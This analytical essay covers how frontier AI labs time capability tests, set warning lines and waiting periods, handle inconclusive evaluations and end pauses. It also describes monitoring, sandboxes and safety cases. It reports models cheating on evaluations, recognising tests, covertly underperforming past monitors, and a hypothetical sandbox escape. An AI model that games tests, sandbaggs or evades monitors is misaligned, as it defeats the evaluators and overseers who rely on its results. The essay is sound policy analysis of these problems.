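After release, developers learn from real use about jailbreaks that no tester thought of and new tools that make the model more capable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents among its sources for assessing risk. A developer can respond by restricting or withdrawing a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. Testing an open-weight model can therefore prevent misuse only if it happens before release.

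### The schedules in use

Anthropic's first policy required testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. It also required testing after every three months of improvements made after training, such as better tools. Version 2.0, in October 2024, kept the fourfold rule but extended the three months to six. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had forced its teams to prioritize frequent testing over more comprehensive tests and better methods.

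When progress accelerates, a testing schedule based on effective compute speeds up automatically, while a calendar rule keeps the same interval between tests. Anthropic's current policy gives the example of effective compute growing ninefold in a year. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months. If two years' growth happened in one, effective compute would grow 81-fold in that year, and a fourfold increase would take less than four months.

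The current policy sets deadlines for publishing reports, but it has no fourfold rule and doesn't specify the interval between tests. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, describing its models' abilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk. Each report covers all of Anthropic's public models and any internal models that pose significantly more risk, through sabotage or automated research, than those in earlier reports. The information may be up to 30 days old at publication, so it could be about seven months old just before the next report.

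Extra risk analyses partly fill this gap. Anthropic must publish one when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. For an internal model that poses significantly more risk, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of reaching that conclusion. A designated officer approves relevant deployment decisions on the basis of the company's risk assessments, so the risks can still be checked before internal use. But the public may not learn of the risk until the model has been in use for weeks, too late for outside criticism to affect the decision to start using it.

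OpenAI, by contrast, ties its checks to stages in a model's life. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists three stages, research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. During research, when developers know least about how a model will behave, OpenAI relies mainly on monitoring and on sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a model can reach. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models repeatedly try to break out of the sandboxes to find weaknesses. Once employees or customers start using a model, it has much wider access, and OpenAI relies more on having trained the model to behave well and on controls around it.

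Each review assesses whether all the protections together are adequate for the model's abilities and for the access it is about to get, so the same model could pass at one stage and fail at the next. Tying reviews to stages is better than scheduling them by calendar, because the check cannot come after the step it guards. It helps less when a model becomes dangerous in the middle of a stage, such as during a long training run. OpenAI says that it requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, but its post sets no testing interval and says only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions.

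Some schedules continue after release. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed under EU rules to consider, at least every six months, whether to update its safety reports on its most capable models. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's abilities or a new integration increases the risk.

### How far below the threshold should the warning line be?

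Any gap between tests gives a model time to cross the threshold unnoticed. The warning line has to allow for that gap, and also for the time it takes to prepare safeguards. Suppose that ability doubles every *d* months, that tests come every *T* months, and that safeguards take *L* months to prepare. In the worst case, the developer's best model scores just below the warning line at one test. The developer discovers that its models have passed the line *T* months later, and then needs another *L* months for the safeguards. If development continues throughout, ability grows over that time by a factor of

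2^((T + L)/d)

The warning line must be below the threshold by at least the factor by which ability could grow in the time between tests plus the time it takes to put safeguards in place. If ability doubles every four months, tests come every three months and safeguards take one month, ability could double once in that time, so the factor is 2. With tests every six months and safeguards that take two, it could double twice, so the factor is 4. If the threshold is completing tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours, the warning line would be at 20 hours in the first case and 10 in the second.

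| Ability doubles every | Tests every 3 months, safeguards take 1 | Tests every 6 months, safeguards take 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.4 | 2 |
| 4 months | 2 | 4 |
| 2 months | 4 | 16 |

A lower line also produces more false alarms. The developer can avoid some of them by agreeing to stop development as soon as a model passes the line. *L* then drops out of the formula, and with tests every six months and a four-month doubling time, the factor falls from 4 to about 2.8. The developer can therefore choose between a lower line and a pause while it builds the safeguards.

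Anthropic's first policy had a fixed buffer of this kind, a factor of six. If that buffer measured effective compute, as the testing interval did, a model could grow fourfold before its next test and still have a factor of 1.5 left. At ninefold growth a year, Anthropic would then have had a little over two months to prepare safeguards. Version 2.0 dropped the number because, Anthropic wrote, the science of evaluations was too immature to predict the precise buffer needed. Instead, the company had to make a positive case that its models were sufficiently far from the thresholds, with informal estimates of how further progress would affect them. Anthropic was probably right about the science, but the change made the buffer harder for outsiders to check. Version 2.0 also doubled the testing interval for improvements after training, which would have required a larger buffer under the formula.

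The formula assumes steady growth on a scale where doubling has a clear meaning. It works for the length of a task but not for the percentage of questions a model answers correctly, which cannot double once it is above 50. The growth assumption is also doubtful at present. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that progress has been much faster since roughly the summer of 2026. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that METR published findings in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

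Suppose a developer sets its line for a four-month doubling time, with tests every three months and one month for safeguards, and the doubling time then falls to two months. In those four months, ability quadruples where the developer expected it to double, so the model is at twice the threshold by the time the safeguards are ready. With six-monthly tests and two months for safeguards, it would be at four times the threshold. thezvi points out in *Quickly, There's No Time* that small changes in acceleration can dramatically change when things happen. A cautious developer would therefore use the shortest doubling time it considers plausible, even if last year's average was longer.

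Ability can also rise suddenly. A new training method or set of tools may add more in a week than the previous three months did, so developers should test after every such change as well as on fixed dates. If nobody knows how to build the safeguards, *L* has no upper limit and the formula fails. No warning line is then low enough, and the developer has to stop before it reaches the threshold.

### Waiting periods

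Even with a review before every stage, a company can start using a new model to develop its successor within days. A waiting period sets a minimum time before it can do so. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build the next ones. La Nación, an Argentine newspaper, reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

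On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a delay to the training of its next model and a trial of a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, of about 60 to 90 days, for frontier models that are much more capable than earlier ones. Mynavi News reports that the responsible government agency could extend that wait.

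Safety work is exempt from Anthropic's trial. Once the company has confirmed that a model is safe to use internally, its staff may use it for safety and security research during the 14 days, while capability research waits. But the two kinds of research overlap. Using a model to find faults in training software, for example, may make the next model both safer and more capable. Anthropic decides for itself which kind of research it is doing.

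*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a stricter design. A developer must file a hash of each new checkpoint with an auditor, then wait a fixed number of days before using the checkpoint internally for anything except safety testing. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights, so the developer cannot file one model and then use another. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident, such as an attack by another model.

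A developer might try to evade the rule by making many small improvements and claiming that none was big enough to count. To prevent this, annawang compares each checkpoint with the last model to complete its wait, so that small gains add up. The rule covers the whole model family as soon as one checkpoint is substantially more capable, and a developer that wrongly claims a model is exempt would face a penalty. The design still depends on how people measure "substantially more capable", which raises the same problems as any other capability threshold.

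The proposal also deliberately leaves a large gap by letting developers keep training the checkpoint during the wait, although each later version needs its own wait before internal use. annawang decided against blocking further training because that would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Better algorithms would also accumulate during the delay, and developers could apply them all at once when it ended.

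Others object that the waits are too short to slow AI progress much. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the idea in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays were this short because researchers can keep working with the best AI already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one. Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. If longer waits kept adding delay at about the same rate, gaining one year would take a wait of roughly six months.

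The figures depend on one uncertain model of the future, but the reasoning behind them is convincing. A wait can slow research only to the extent that the older model is a worse assistant. The AI Futures Project has discussed a rule that would widen this difference by barring developers from using AI systems for AI research until nine months after training. Some critics think no waiting period is enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, who wants to ban AI that is "too powerful for humans to control".

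Amodei replies that even a limited delay stops a new model from starting on the next generation immediately, and Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time. The wait also gives human researchers time to study the new model. This is the better argument for 14 days, because even if the trial does little to slow AI development, it guarantees testers two weeks to find problems before the model helps design its successor.

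However, a fixed wait ends on schedule whatever the testers find. If they discover a danger on the thirteenth day, or have not finished testing, the waiting rule still allows the model to be used on the fifteenth. A developer therefore also needs a gate, and should start using the model for research only after the wait has ended and the model has passed the tests. The tests for this step barely exist yet. As Business Standard notes, there is no common method for deciding whether a model can safely help to train its successor.

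### Hurried testing

A test can be run at the right time and still be too short. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews between the release of GPT-4 in 2023 and the spring of 2025. Automated tests, the first step in OpenAI's procedure, let a company put thousands of questions to a model very quickly, but automation does much less to shorten a laboratory study with human novices.

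Hurried tests also make a model look safer than it is, because finding what a model can do takes repeated attempts. Suppose a long task takes a model four days and testers need three more days to study the result and improve their method. They can complete two rounds in a 14-day wait, eight in 60 days and twelve in 90. If the model fails in the first two rounds, they cannot easily tell whether it lacks the ability or they have not yet found the right tools and instructions.

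Newer models probably need longer tests. annawang expects more capable models to have problems that are harder to bring out quickly, including those that arise when many copies work together, when a task runs for a long time, or when a model remembers earlier work. If a fault appears only after three weeks of continuous work, testers cannot find it in two weeks, however many of them there are.

Outside evaluators usually depend on the company for time and access. When Anthropic submits a Risk Report to full external review, it asks the reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving the report. They see a version with almost nothing removed, but their main task is to judge Anthropic's evidence and reasoning. The board may see the report before the review is finished, although Anthropic hopes to have reviews finish first.

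Evaluators who work inside a company could start earlier and would not have to fit all their tests into the few weeks before release. Amodei's legislative proposal would require companies to admit evaluators and give them access similar to an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised this, but thezvi writes that they are not yet providing full access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

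A company that plans ahead can run longer tests. In the warning-line formula, the time a test takes is added to *T* and *L*. If ability doubles every four months, a month-long test requires a line about 16 percent lower than an instant test would. Testers can also begin the slowest studies on an earlier checkpoint while training continues. The developer then has to show that the final model is similar enough to the checkpoint for the results to apply, and repeat the tests whose results are most likely to have changed.

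## What happens when the tests give no clear answer?

Developers can run long, well-timed tests and still be unable to confirm or rule out that a model has crossed a dangerous capability threshold. They then have to fall back on a default, such as waiting or adding safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI faced it with ChatGPT agent two months later and with Astra in August 2026.

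### Why gates stay unresolved

Testers become less certain whether a model has crossed a capability threshold as it gets closer to one. Once the model passes the easy tests, they need harder and slower ones to find out how capable it is. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) notes that determining a model's status takes longer as it nears a threshold.

Easy tests also reach a ceiling, where every new model scores close to the maximum and the test can't separate a model just below the threshold from one well past it. OpenAI runs four tests for its High threshold in biology, and GPT-6 Astra passed the warning line on three of them. But OpenAI's safety report on the model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), warns that two of those tests may have reached their ceiling.

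Safety training also makes scores harder to interpret, because a model that refuses more harmful requests can appear more dangerous. Astra refused more questions on some biology tests than earlier models did, and OpenAI counts such refusals as successes to get a cautious upper limit on ability. Suppose a model answers 55 of 100 questions correctly and refuses 25. It scores 80, which exceeds a warning line of 70 only because the refusals count. OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in Astra's scores to this effect.

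How evaluators count cheating can matter even more. In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model before Astra, to estimate its "50% time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model cheated in some attempts. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer, and in another it used its intermediate submissions to find out about the hidden tests. METR (2026) detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run with the same software, and its estimate depended on how it counted those attempts.

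| How METR counts cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, which amounts to a year and a half of progress if time horizons double every four months. With the 40-hour warning line from the earlier example, GPT-5.6 Sol would be well below the line by METR's standard method and well above it by the other two. It would be above a 10-hour line by all three methods, which is another argument for setting the line low.

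None of the three methods is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have managed the real task without the shortcut. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding those attempts left METR with no data for several long tasks, which are the most useful for measuring a strong model. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR considered none of the figures robust.

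Although one test gave no clear answer, METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI progress. But OpenAI supplied the scores, and the trend would be a poor guide if the model departed from it. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR reports that this did not change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

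Models may also recognise that they are being tested. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. A model that does this could behave better than it would in ordinary use, or deliberately underperform. When OpenAI's testers told Astra to underperform covertly, their monitors could not reliably catch it. Even a clean result is therefore open to doubt. METR was partly reassured that OpenAI had noticed GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour, but it might worry more about a later model that showed much less misbehaviour, because that model could have learned to hide it.

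People can also agree on a score and disagree about what it implies. On 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, every model in OpenAI's July 2025 comparison beat the average human score of 40 percent. That included GPT-4o, which OpenAI had not rated High. One expert might conclude that OpenAI's models had been dangerous for some time, and another that the questions miss what a novice finds hard in a laboratory.

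### Four possible defaults

When tests don't show whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, the developer can proceed as if it hasn't, hold the model until there is better evidence, treat the threshold as crossed and apply the full safeguards, or release the model in a restricted form.

The best argument for proceeding is that danger is unlikely and delay is expensive. In the earlier example of a strict test, about three in four flagged models were safe, so a company that stopped for every flag would mostly hold back harmless products. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the company's early-warning line after improving at cyberattack tasks. Google released a preview in 2025 anyway, but it acknowledged that a revision within months might reach the threshold, and it sped up its work on safeguards.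 Proceeding this way is reasonable if the warning line is far enough below the threshold. OpenAI's framework also leaves room for proceeding, because its requirements apply to models that "cross" a threshold and, read strictly, it requires nothing extra when it is unclear whether a model has done so.

Holding off makes most sense when a better test will be ready soon and a mistake would be permanent, as it would be with downloadable weights. Magic's promise to halt development until its tests are ready is the clearest commitment to holding off by default. OpenAI paused some of its internal work on Astra while it was unsure about the model.

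Treating the threshold as crossed lets a company release the model without waiting for an answer. Anthropic and OpenAI have both done this with their biological weapons thresholds. The case for it is strongest when the safeguards already exist and hinder few legitimate users, because an unnecessary safeguard then does little harm, while a missing one could be disastrous. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for classifying ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence of risk. Newman and colleagues similarly recommend that thresholds include a margin of safety for uncertainty.

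A restricted release limits who can use a model or what they can do with it. Its main advantage is that people can benefit from the model before the tests give a clear answer. In cybersecurity, for example, defenders can use it to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything as good. The developer also learns how the model behaves in real use while few people have access. OpenAI released Astra this way after formally finding the model to be Critical, so Astra is a precedent for restricted release, but not for using it while test results are still unclear.

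### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic chose a default level of protection before it finished testing. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to need only the baseline protections, called ASL-2. A model reaches that threshold if it can significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, produce or use such weapons. But Sonnet 3.7 had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons, and Anthropic expected later models to be near the threshold soon. It decided to put its next, most advanced model under the stricter ASL-3 protections even if it had not yet established that they were necessary. It wanted the protections ready in time and expected to need practice in running them.

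The tests of Opus 4 then added to the doubt. The model was clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the weapons-related tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4 improved less and did not approach the threshold. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, but it ruled out a need for ASL-4, the next level up. It released Opus 4 under ASL-3 and continued testing.

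For users, the main change was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read prompts and answers in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous content. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic accepted that they would sometimes block legitimate questions, and it offered exemptions to organisations it had vetted. It also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, including a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. Because the weights are large files, this limit makes them harder to steal unnoticed.

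Anthropic called the decision precautionary, but its policy may have required it. According to Anthropic's summary of the policy, the stricter standard was mandatory for any model that had reached the threshold or that the company had "not yet determined" to be sufficiently far below it, so doubt alone was enough to trigger the standard. Anthropic reserved the right to remove the protections if Opus 4 turned out not to need them, but in its July 2026 policy it promises to maintain or improve them.

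### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks. OpenAI had to decide whether the agent could help novices enough to count as High capability in biology. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports mixed results.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | No better than earlier models, though above the average human score |
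| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Best of the models tested, but below the median of 42% for scientists with PhDs |
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | Above 63%, the score of a PhD expert at the 80th percentile, but below the experts' consensus score of 80% |
| Ten hard questions that depend on searching the literature | Four correct, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3 |
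| A computer-based task on obtaining a pathogen | Partly successful |

SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, set the literature questions and the task on obtaining a pathogen. During SecureBio's testing, the agent's behaviour appeared to change. It began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning, without its usual searches, and on some questions it did worse than o3. Those low scores are weak evidence of what the agent could do when working properly.

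Seven specialists in biosafety and biosecurity also spent three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse dangerous requests. They thought it could substantially help graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. Inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgement, and the model made errors that could set back even a semi-experienced person by months. But the experts still saw a real threat from a resourceful, persistent novice. This evidence does not clearly show whether the agent had crossed a threshold defined by help to novices.

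OpenAI decided to treat the agent as High. It reasoned that its previous models had already been close to the threshold and that several small improvements could together push a model past it. This is a good argument against judging each model only by its improvement over the last one. If every release added 5 percent, no single step would look alarming, but ability would double in about 15 releases.

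Boaz Barak of OpenAI could not be sure that the model would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but he thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without comprehensive safeguards (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI trained the agent to refuse requests that might help someone make a biological weapon, and it set up systems to flag suspicious requests for expert review. The rating was public, but a critical commentary, *ChatGPT Agent*, objected that OpenAI had not said whether its security controls met the High standard, and that outsiders could hardly check such a claim anyway.

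### Astra, August and September 2026

After several days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity ability in its Astra model, and announced this the next day. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access, and let other work continue under constant monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI also paused some training, partly because of the Hugging Face attack.

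OpenAI in effect combined two defaults by holding back the work it could not yet protect and treating the threshold as crossed for the rest. A formal finding of Critical could have halted all further development.

OpenAI then had to find better evidence. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but some of the answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. On this version, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also used two previously unknown flaws.

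Experts also tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found new flaws in both. It built an attack that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a file. On the operating system, it turned an ordinary user's access into full control. On 1 September, 25 days after its first announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

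These demonstrations are stronger evidence than a benchmark score because they are close to the ability the threshold describes. They still left room for judgement, because one way to meet OpenAI's definition is to find and exploit flaws in "many" hardened critical systems, and the company described attacks on one browser and one operating system in addition to the V8 results.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, but only a small group of testers got its most advanced cyber features, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The public version could do defensive work such as secure code review but would not create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Trusted users in OpenAI's Daybreak programme would get more access later. OpenAI has a commercial reason to widen access, because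 it sees sales to cyber defenders as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026).

Such restrictions prevent less harm if attackers can get around them. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore backs up the refusals with classifiers and stricter limits on accounts it considers risky.

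### Release, restrict or wait?

A simple calculation shows how a developer might choose. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, and openly releasing a dangerous model does 100 units of harm. A restricted release costs 5 units in lost benefits and prevents 80 percent of the harm. A hold lasts four weeks, costs 2 units a week, and ends with a conclusive test. If the test shows that the model is dangerous, the developer adds safeguards that cost 15 units and prevent all the harm. Treating the threshold as crossed means adding those safeguards immediately.

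| Choice | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | 0.2 × 100 | 20 |
| Full safeguards immediately | 15 | 15 |
| Four-week hold at 2 a week | (4 × 2) + (0.2 × 15) | 11 |
| Restricted release | 5 + (0.2 × 100 × 0.2) | 9 |
| Four-week hold at 1 a week | (4 × 1) + (0.2 × 15) | 7 |

Restricted release is the best choice if each week of waiting causes a loss of 2. The hold is better if the weekly loss is 1, and the two are equal at 1.5.

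The developer doesn't need a precise estimate of the chance of danger to make this choice. When the loss from waiting is 2 a week, restricted release is best if that chance is between about 6 and 50 percent. When the loss is 1 a week, the hold is best between about 5 and 73 percent. So experts who disagree widely about what a test score implies may still agree on what to do.

Preparation can change which option is best. If the developer has already built most of the safeguards and can apply them for 8 instead of 15, applying them immediately is better than either a restricted release or a hold at 2 a week. Anthropic made this kind of precaution cheaper by starting work on ASL-3 before it had tested Opus 4.

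### How long should a hold last?

The calculation assumes that the test at the end of the hold will be conclusive, but developers often can't count on that. Suppose there is some chance, *q*, that the result is still unclear after four weeks and the developer then falls back on a restricted release. At 1 a week, the expected loss from holding is

4 + 3(1 − q) + 9q = 7 + 6q

This is less than the 9 lost by a restricted release only if *q* is below one-third. A developer that is unsure about a model should therefore hold it only if a test has a good chance of settling the question.

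Testers may also ask for more time. If they ask for another four weeks after the first four, the choice looks the same as it did at the start, with an expected loss of 7 from waiting and 9 from a restricted release. The developer could keep extending the hold on this reasoning, even though an eight-week hold has a total expected loss of 11. A time limit set at the start guards against this. In the example, a planned hold breaks even with a restricted release at six weeks if each week of waiting adds 1 to the loss, and at three weeks if it adds 2.

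The developer must also decide in advance what happens if the testing deadline passes without a clear answer. Releasing the model openly at that point would let the developer benefit from slow or inconclusive tests, while requiring full safeguards would give it a reason to pay for good tests and finish them early. Full safeguards are therefore the better default where they exist. If nobody knows how to build them, the model should stay on hold, because passing a deadline doesn't make it safer.

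According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), when an alert signals a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the company's teams should pause the internal activity involved if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Automated monitors check a model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to more powerful systems, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors picking up a concern. If the system finds a likely violation, it pages the safety, security and research teams.

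The rule applies to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It covers tests that involve tools, as well as reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Since 7 August 2026, it has covered all use of Astra with tools. If each of the two steps takes the full half hour, an activity could continue for an hour after the first sign of trouble. The pause also depends on staff following the rule.

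A hold is a sensible default here because stopping one training job or test usually does little harm and is easy to reverse, although the monitoring uses a lot of computing power. Staff can often resolve a single alert by reading the record of what the model did. Deciding whether a whole model has crossed a threshold takes much longer, and delaying its release affects many more people.

### Who has to prove what?

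The default depends partly on who bears the burden of proof. Unclear results tend to lead to release if someone has to show that a model is dangerous before the developer must act, and to a hold or more safeguards if the developer has to show that the model is safe. The rule that Anthropic applied to Opus 4 put the burden on Anthropic. Its current policy recommends that every frontier developer near a threshold make a strong argument for safety, but Anthropic will not commit to following all its industry-wide recommendations if competitors do not.

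Proving that a model has an ability is much easier than proving that it lacks one. One successful attack on a hardened browser shows that Astra can carry out such an attack. But to be 95 percent confident that a model succeeds at a task less than 1 percent of the time, testers need about 300 attempts without a success. Even then, the result applies only to the prompts and tools they used.

A developer that had to prove complete safety could never release anything. Anthropic's old requirement that a model be "sufficiently far below" a threshold is more workable, because testers can show that a model fails at tasks much easier than the dangerous one. But "sufficiently" needs a definition. Safeguards also need a defined standard, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised OpenAI's framework for generally not stating how certain the company must be that its safeguards work.

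Newman and colleagues argue that companies should not decide alone what is safe enough. They compare AI with food and medicine, where independent institutions set the tolerable risk and check that manufacturers comply. Putting the burden of proof on a developer achieves little if the developer also judges the proof. In the example above, a company that counted only a tenth of the potential harm would put the expected loss from open release at 2 and prefer open release to every other choice.

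### When every doubt counts as a crossing

One objection to treating doubtful models as dangerous is that the threshold loses its meaning. OpenAI said of GPT-5, in almost the same words it had used for ChatGPT agent, that it lacked definitive evidence and was taking a precautionary approach. More than a year after the ChatGPT agent decision, it still described Astra's High rating in biology as precautionary. In practice, OpenAI applies the safeguards as soon as it can't rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, which happens before a crossing is proven.

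A precautionary rating has drawbacks. Governments and biosecurity experts need to know whether AI can now help novices make weapons, and they can't learn that from the rating. The company also has less reason to finish the tests once the safeguards are running, and legitimate researchers face refusals that may be unnecessary.

But neither company has treated every uncertain result as a crossed threshold. Anthropic ruled out ASL-4 for Opus 4, and OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent below High in cybersecurity and Astra below High in self-improvement. The thresholds still distinguish between models, but at a lower level of ability than their wording suggests. Warning lines are meant to do this, so it is not by itself a good reason to abandon the practice.

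A more serious concern is that companies may be cautious only when they have little to lose by it. Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent both went on sale with safeguards that their developers had already been preparing. Treating a model as Critical is harder, because under OpenAI's framework that can mean stopping development. Astra is better evidence that doubt can change a company's behavior, since OpenAI paused some of its work before it had a firm answer.

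OpenAI's handling of Astra also suggests a way to keep the threshold meaningful. The company first announced that it could not rule out Critical ability and later announced that the model had reached it, so outsiders could tell the suspicion from the finding. They could do the same with a precautionary rating if the company named the test that would settle the question and set a date for the result. OpenAI says further laboratory studies with novices might change Astra's biology rating, but it has given no date.

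## What ends a pause, and who decides?

A pause can end in three ways: a date passes, the developer puts named safeguards in place, or someone with authority accepts a safety case, a structured argument that the next step is safe enough. The 2026 pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic relied mostly on dates and safeguards, and the companies' own leaders decided when work could restart. Outside evaluators have begun to examine the evidence but do not make the decision. Most American rules on frontier AI only require companies to disclose what they do.

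### A date, a safeguard or an argument

Suppose a model in training gets onto the internet through a badly configured server, and the developer stops the run. If the pause ends on a set date, the run might restart after two weeks. If it ends when a named safeguard is in place, the run restarts once engineers have fixed the server and confirmed that the model can't get out that way again. If it ends when a safety case is approved, reviewers must accept an argument that the model is unlikely to do serious harm by any route, including routes it hasn't tried.

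Outsiders can easily check a fixed end date, and staff and customers can plan around it. But time alone doesn't make a model safer, so the date works best as the earliest the pause can end or as a deadline for reviewing progress.

If a pause ends only when named safeguards are in place, the restart depends on work that reduces the risk. Engineers usually know how to prevent the incident they have just had, but a list of safeguards based on that incident may not cover the next one. A developer that writes the list during the pause can also choose safeguards it has nearly finished. Publishing the list at the start would prevent this and let outsiders see whether the developer had done what it promised.

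A safety case can cover dangers that nobody listed, because the developer has to argue that the whole arrangement is safe. It also leaves the most to judgement, so two reviewers can read the same argument and disagree. A developer with no good argument could stay paused indefinitely. The three ways to end a pause work better together. A developer could set a minimum period, always require certain safeguards, and restart only if reviewers accept the safety case.

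### The parts of a safety case

AI developers borrowed the safety case from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case's argument to a given context. This matters for AI because an argument that a model is safe in a sealed test environment doesn't show that it is safe with access to an employee's email.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies safety cases to developing a model as well as deploying it, and takes "safe enough" to mean that the system does not pose unacceptable risk. A developer therefore has to decide how much risk it would accept before it can finish its safety case. Stelling and colleagues found that hardly any company has published such a limit.

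A typical case starts from one broad claim, breaks it into narrower ones, and gives evidence for each. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, is assessing four claims of this kind at OpenAI. They concern subversion, meaning that a model covertly works against its developer's intentions:

- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developer.
- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
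- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

The claim about monitors supports two of the other claims. If monitors can't detect subversive reasoning, a clean record in tests and internal use means much less, because testers may have missed the attempts.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. Earlier that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company already wrote safety cases before runs it expected to make a model meaningfully more capable. According to The Free Press Journal, he presented safety cases as a way to correct older policies' focus on finished models.

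Technical safeguards, one of three parts of OpenAI's guidelines, cover alignment (whether the model does what its developers intend), containment and monitoring. For alignment, developers would check the training tasks and the software that grades them, so that a model doesn't earn rewards for cheating. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should also track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds at which the result blocks the run. Automated graders should not see the model's chain of thought, because a model trained on grades of its reasoning might learn to hide that reasoning.

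For containment, developers would use checkpoints from frontier runs to attack the sandboxes and any other service the model could reach. These attacks would also need a safety analysis. For monitoring, OpenAI wants records that nobody can alter and systems that catch nearly all misaligned actions. An urgent alert would go to a person on call. If nobody acknowledged it in time, the run would pause automatically, according to *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. An automatic pause is safer than OpenAI's 30-minute rule, which depends on staff to stop the activity.

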